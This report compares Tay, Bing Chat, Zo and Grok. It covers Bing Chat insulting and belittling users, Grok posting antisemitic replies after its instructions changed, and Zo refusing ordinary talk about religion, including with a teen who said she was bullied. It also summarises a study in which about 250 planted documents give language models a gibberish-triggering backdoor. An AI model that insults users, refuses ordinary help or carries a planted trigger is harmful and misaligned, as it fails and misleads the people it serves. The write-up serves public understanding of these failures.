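The bot insulted other testers. Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter for the Associated Press, asked it whether Microsoft should shut it down. In Allyn's radio report *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*, O'Brien recalls that the bot mocked his face, teeth and posture and told him that people compared him to Hitler.

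Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, attributed the trouble to chats of 15 or more questions. Long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five questions per chat and 50 per day, and said in another *The new Bing & Edge* post that most people found their answer within five. The bot also began to end conversations when people asked about its feelings.

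As with Tay, Microsoft released a chatbot to the public, people pushed it to see what it would do, and the company hurriedly restricted it. Roose admitted to testing its limits, as Tay's users had done with worse intentions. Microsoft was more careful with this release, requiring people to join a waiting list and sign in with a Microsoft account. Even so, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Allyn that the preview had reached a million testers.

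### A model that stayed the same

According to Tay's website, the bot would get smarter as people chatted with it. Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's large language model GPT-4, worked differently. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists what the model received before each reply: the user's message, the recent conversation, search results and Microsoft's standing instructions. José Hernández-Orallo, who had tested GPT-4 before its release, told the Financial Times (2023) that GPT-4 was "frozen" and "does not learn anymore".

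Roose's questions about a shadow self could therefore affect later replies in the same chat, but not what the bot told anyone else. This is why Microsoft's remedy was as simple as letting users click a broom icon to clear the conversation and start a new one. A new chat would not have removed anything a model had learned from its users.

Users could still influence later versions. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* mentions that Microsoft was using human feedback to improve the bot, much as OpenAI had used raters' scores for ChatGPT. But this method lets the company choose which feedback to use and test the result before releasing it.

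How much this difference matters depends on whether Tay learned its abusive language or mostly echoed it, which is still disputed. If Tay learned it, Bing Chat had a different fault. If Tay mostly repeated dictated words, or built its replies from the message it was answering, the two bots were more alike than their technology suggests, because a user's latest message could steer either one's output. But Bing Chat needed much less prompting, since nobody dictated its declarations of love.

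The two also differed in who got hurt. Tay posted abuse about Zoe Quinn on a public network. Bing Chat insulted the person it was talking to, and other people found out because testers published their conversations.

Bing Chat may have one more link to Tay. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told Allyn that Bing Chat's training data probably included conversations from Reddit and 4chan. If so, text from 4chan, whose users baited Tay, could have reached Bing Chat without any of those users talking to it. Microsoft would not discuss the data, so this remains an informed guess.

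### What Microsoft could have found out first

Scott responded to the Roose conversation that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later made a similar defence, reproduced by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team. He said the company had built a "safety harness" before launch but could not do all the work of aligning the model (getting it to behave as intended) in a simulation.

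This view has some merit. Microsoft tested Bing Chat much more thoroughly than the public record suggests it tested Tay. Microsoft and OpenAI began trying to provoke harmful answers from GPT-4 in late summer 2022, and a team of specialists then repeatedly tried to break the Bing version. Even so, a million people will try things that a team of specialists won't. Mehdi called the bad conversations "a handful of examples out of many, many thousands".

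But a lab could have found the behavior that Roose saw. His conversation took one person, two hours and no special equipment. Mehdi acknowledged that Microsoft hadn't held hours-long conversations with the bot about personal matters during development. Microsoft's account of its safety work describes a program that simulates a user in conversations with Bing Chat, and such a program could also have continued past the fifteenth question. Allyn thought Roose's experience was probably hard to predict. Perhaps nobody would have guessed that the bot would say it was in love, but long chats were an obvious thing to try.

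Microsoft had also already tested the bot outside the lab. On 23 November 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on the company's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney. Mollman reports that when Gupta compared the chatbot to a robot named Sofia and then threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, noted that the complaint came a week before ChatGPT's launch and described the same argumentative behavior that testers saw in February.

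Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020. According to Windows Central, Gupta swore at the bot as they argued, which fits Microsoft's later explanation that the model picks up a user's tone. The Microsoft representative who answered the complaint apparently did not understand what it was about. The complaint may never have reached the people building Bing Chat, in which case Microsoft would have failed to pass on a report of the problem, rather than been unable to find it.

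Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, which found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 there, then confirmed it. It is unclear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4 or an older model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had advised further training before the February launch.

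Like the Tay story, this case involved weak testing before release and a failure to act on test results. Hostile users played a smaller part. O'Brien's question was blunt, but any customer might ask something similar.

### Zo and the opposite failure

Tay's successor, Zo, shows what can happen when a company overcorrects. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes its writer's on-and-off chats with Zo over more than a year, up to July 2018. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo was sympathetic and asked what had happened, but when she wrote that she got bullied for being Muslim, it said it had no interest in chatting about religion.

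The refusals were also uneven. Zo chatted readily about going to church on Sunday but dismissed a remark that a song had played at the writer's bar mitzvah. If the writer kept mentioning a forbidden subject, Zo left the conversation. Microsoft had aimed Zo at teenagers, so a Jewish or Muslim teenager would have run into these refusals far more often than a troll.

In 2016, Azeem Azhar suggested screening users' messages for words such as "Holocaust". Zo shows the problem with doing this crudely. Because its filter reacted to single words, Zo gave the same reply to a slur as to a child asking for help.

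It didn't reliably stop Zo from making offensive remarks either. BuzzFeed News reported in 2017 that Zo called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message to a reporter, who had asked about healthcare. Microsoft said it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. BuzzFeed News also reported that Zo used the same underlying technology as Tay and had learned its personality from public conversations and some private ones. Training data is therefore a plausible source of the remark. The remark is also a small piece of evidence that Tay could have produced some of its offensive posts without help from 4chan.

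Pandorabots, which hosts chatbots, had a narrower safeguard. It let its bots remember details within one conversation but required a human supervisor to approve anything a bot would retain for everyone. Its chief executive told Quartz that 4chan users had organised several failed attempts to corrupt one of its bots, Mitsuku. The approval step protects against a bot learning from trolls, but it wouldn't stop a bot from obeying a "repeat after me" command, and it wouldn't have helped with Bing Chat, where the problems stayed within single conversations.

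### Grok's sixteen hours

The closest repeat of Tay came in July 2025 on the same platform, Twitter, which had been renamed X. Its owner, Elon Musk, also ran xAI, whose chatbot, Grok, replies to people's posts there. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a letter on a US Senate (2025) website, 14 senators and two members of the House of Representatives wrote that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope about Jews more than 100 times in an hour.

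Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update had introduced "deprecated code" that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. Maginative, an AI news site, dates the update to about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July and says the episode lasted 16 hours, about as long as Tay's first run.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* traces the fault to Grok's instructions. Grok runs on a large language model and, like Bing Chat, gets standing instructions with each request. Some of these told it to match the tone and context of posts on X and not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, so it was liable to reply to hateful threads with hateful posts. By this account, nobody had retrained the model, and xAI fixed the problem by taking Grok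 offline and rewriting the instructions.

This resembles Microsoft's explanation of Bing Chat's tone, except that xAI had asked for the mirroring. Grok is also a better example than Tay of a bot that reflects Twitter, because xAI has said that other people's posts on X set Grok's tone, while researchers have had to guess where Tay's posts came from.

Still, xAI's account leaves questions unanswered. "Deprecated" suggests that old code slipped back in, but Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had added the line about politically incorrect claims to Grok's public instructions only days earlier, over the 4 July weekend. The revised instructions kept a version of the line, with an added requirement for empirical evidence. Musk first blamed Grok for being too compliant with users. Then, on 12 July, he complained that "too much garbage" was coming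 in at the level of the underlying model, which xAI had just cleared of responsibility. He was describing how hard Grok's politics were to adjust, so his complaint doesn't directly contradict the apology, but it suggests that new instructions weren't a complete fix.

All three parts of the Tay story appear in these explanations, but some have stronger evidence than others. Hostile users supplied some of the text that Grok imitated, though much of it was already on X and its writers may not have meant to trap a chatbot. Bad training data may have contributed, as Czopek also thought likely. The evidence is clearest for weak testing. The members of Congress saw "clear and significant gaps" in xAI's review before release, and asked whether it had tested the July update for antisemitism at all. Running the new instructions on a few dozen hateful threads would probably have exposed the problem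 in an afternoon. xAI also had less excuse than Microsoft, because Grok had cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust only two months before. The company had blamed that on an "unauthorized modification" and promised more checks.

### How little planted text it takes

Security catalogues list Tay as a case of data poisoning. Neither Bing Chat nor Grok is known to have suffered this attack, but experiments suggest that it is a realistic danger for large language models. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*. Their researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and added doctored documents to the training text. The aim was to make the models produce gibberish whenever their input contained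 a particular phrase.

About 250 planted documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, while 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the planted documents made up a far smaller share of its training data, roughly 0.00016 percent. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as models grow, whereas a fixed number of documents is much easier to produce.

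Gibberish is a mild result, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. They did not show that the same number would work on larger commercial models or could teach a model something more complicated, such as a prejudice. Unlike in the usual story about Tay, the planted text goes in before release, and a company could test the finished model thoroughly without ever typing the phrase that triggers the gibberish. The experiment supports the warning people usually draw from Tay, that strangers can corrupt a system through the text it learns from, but it is not evidence that this happened to Tay.
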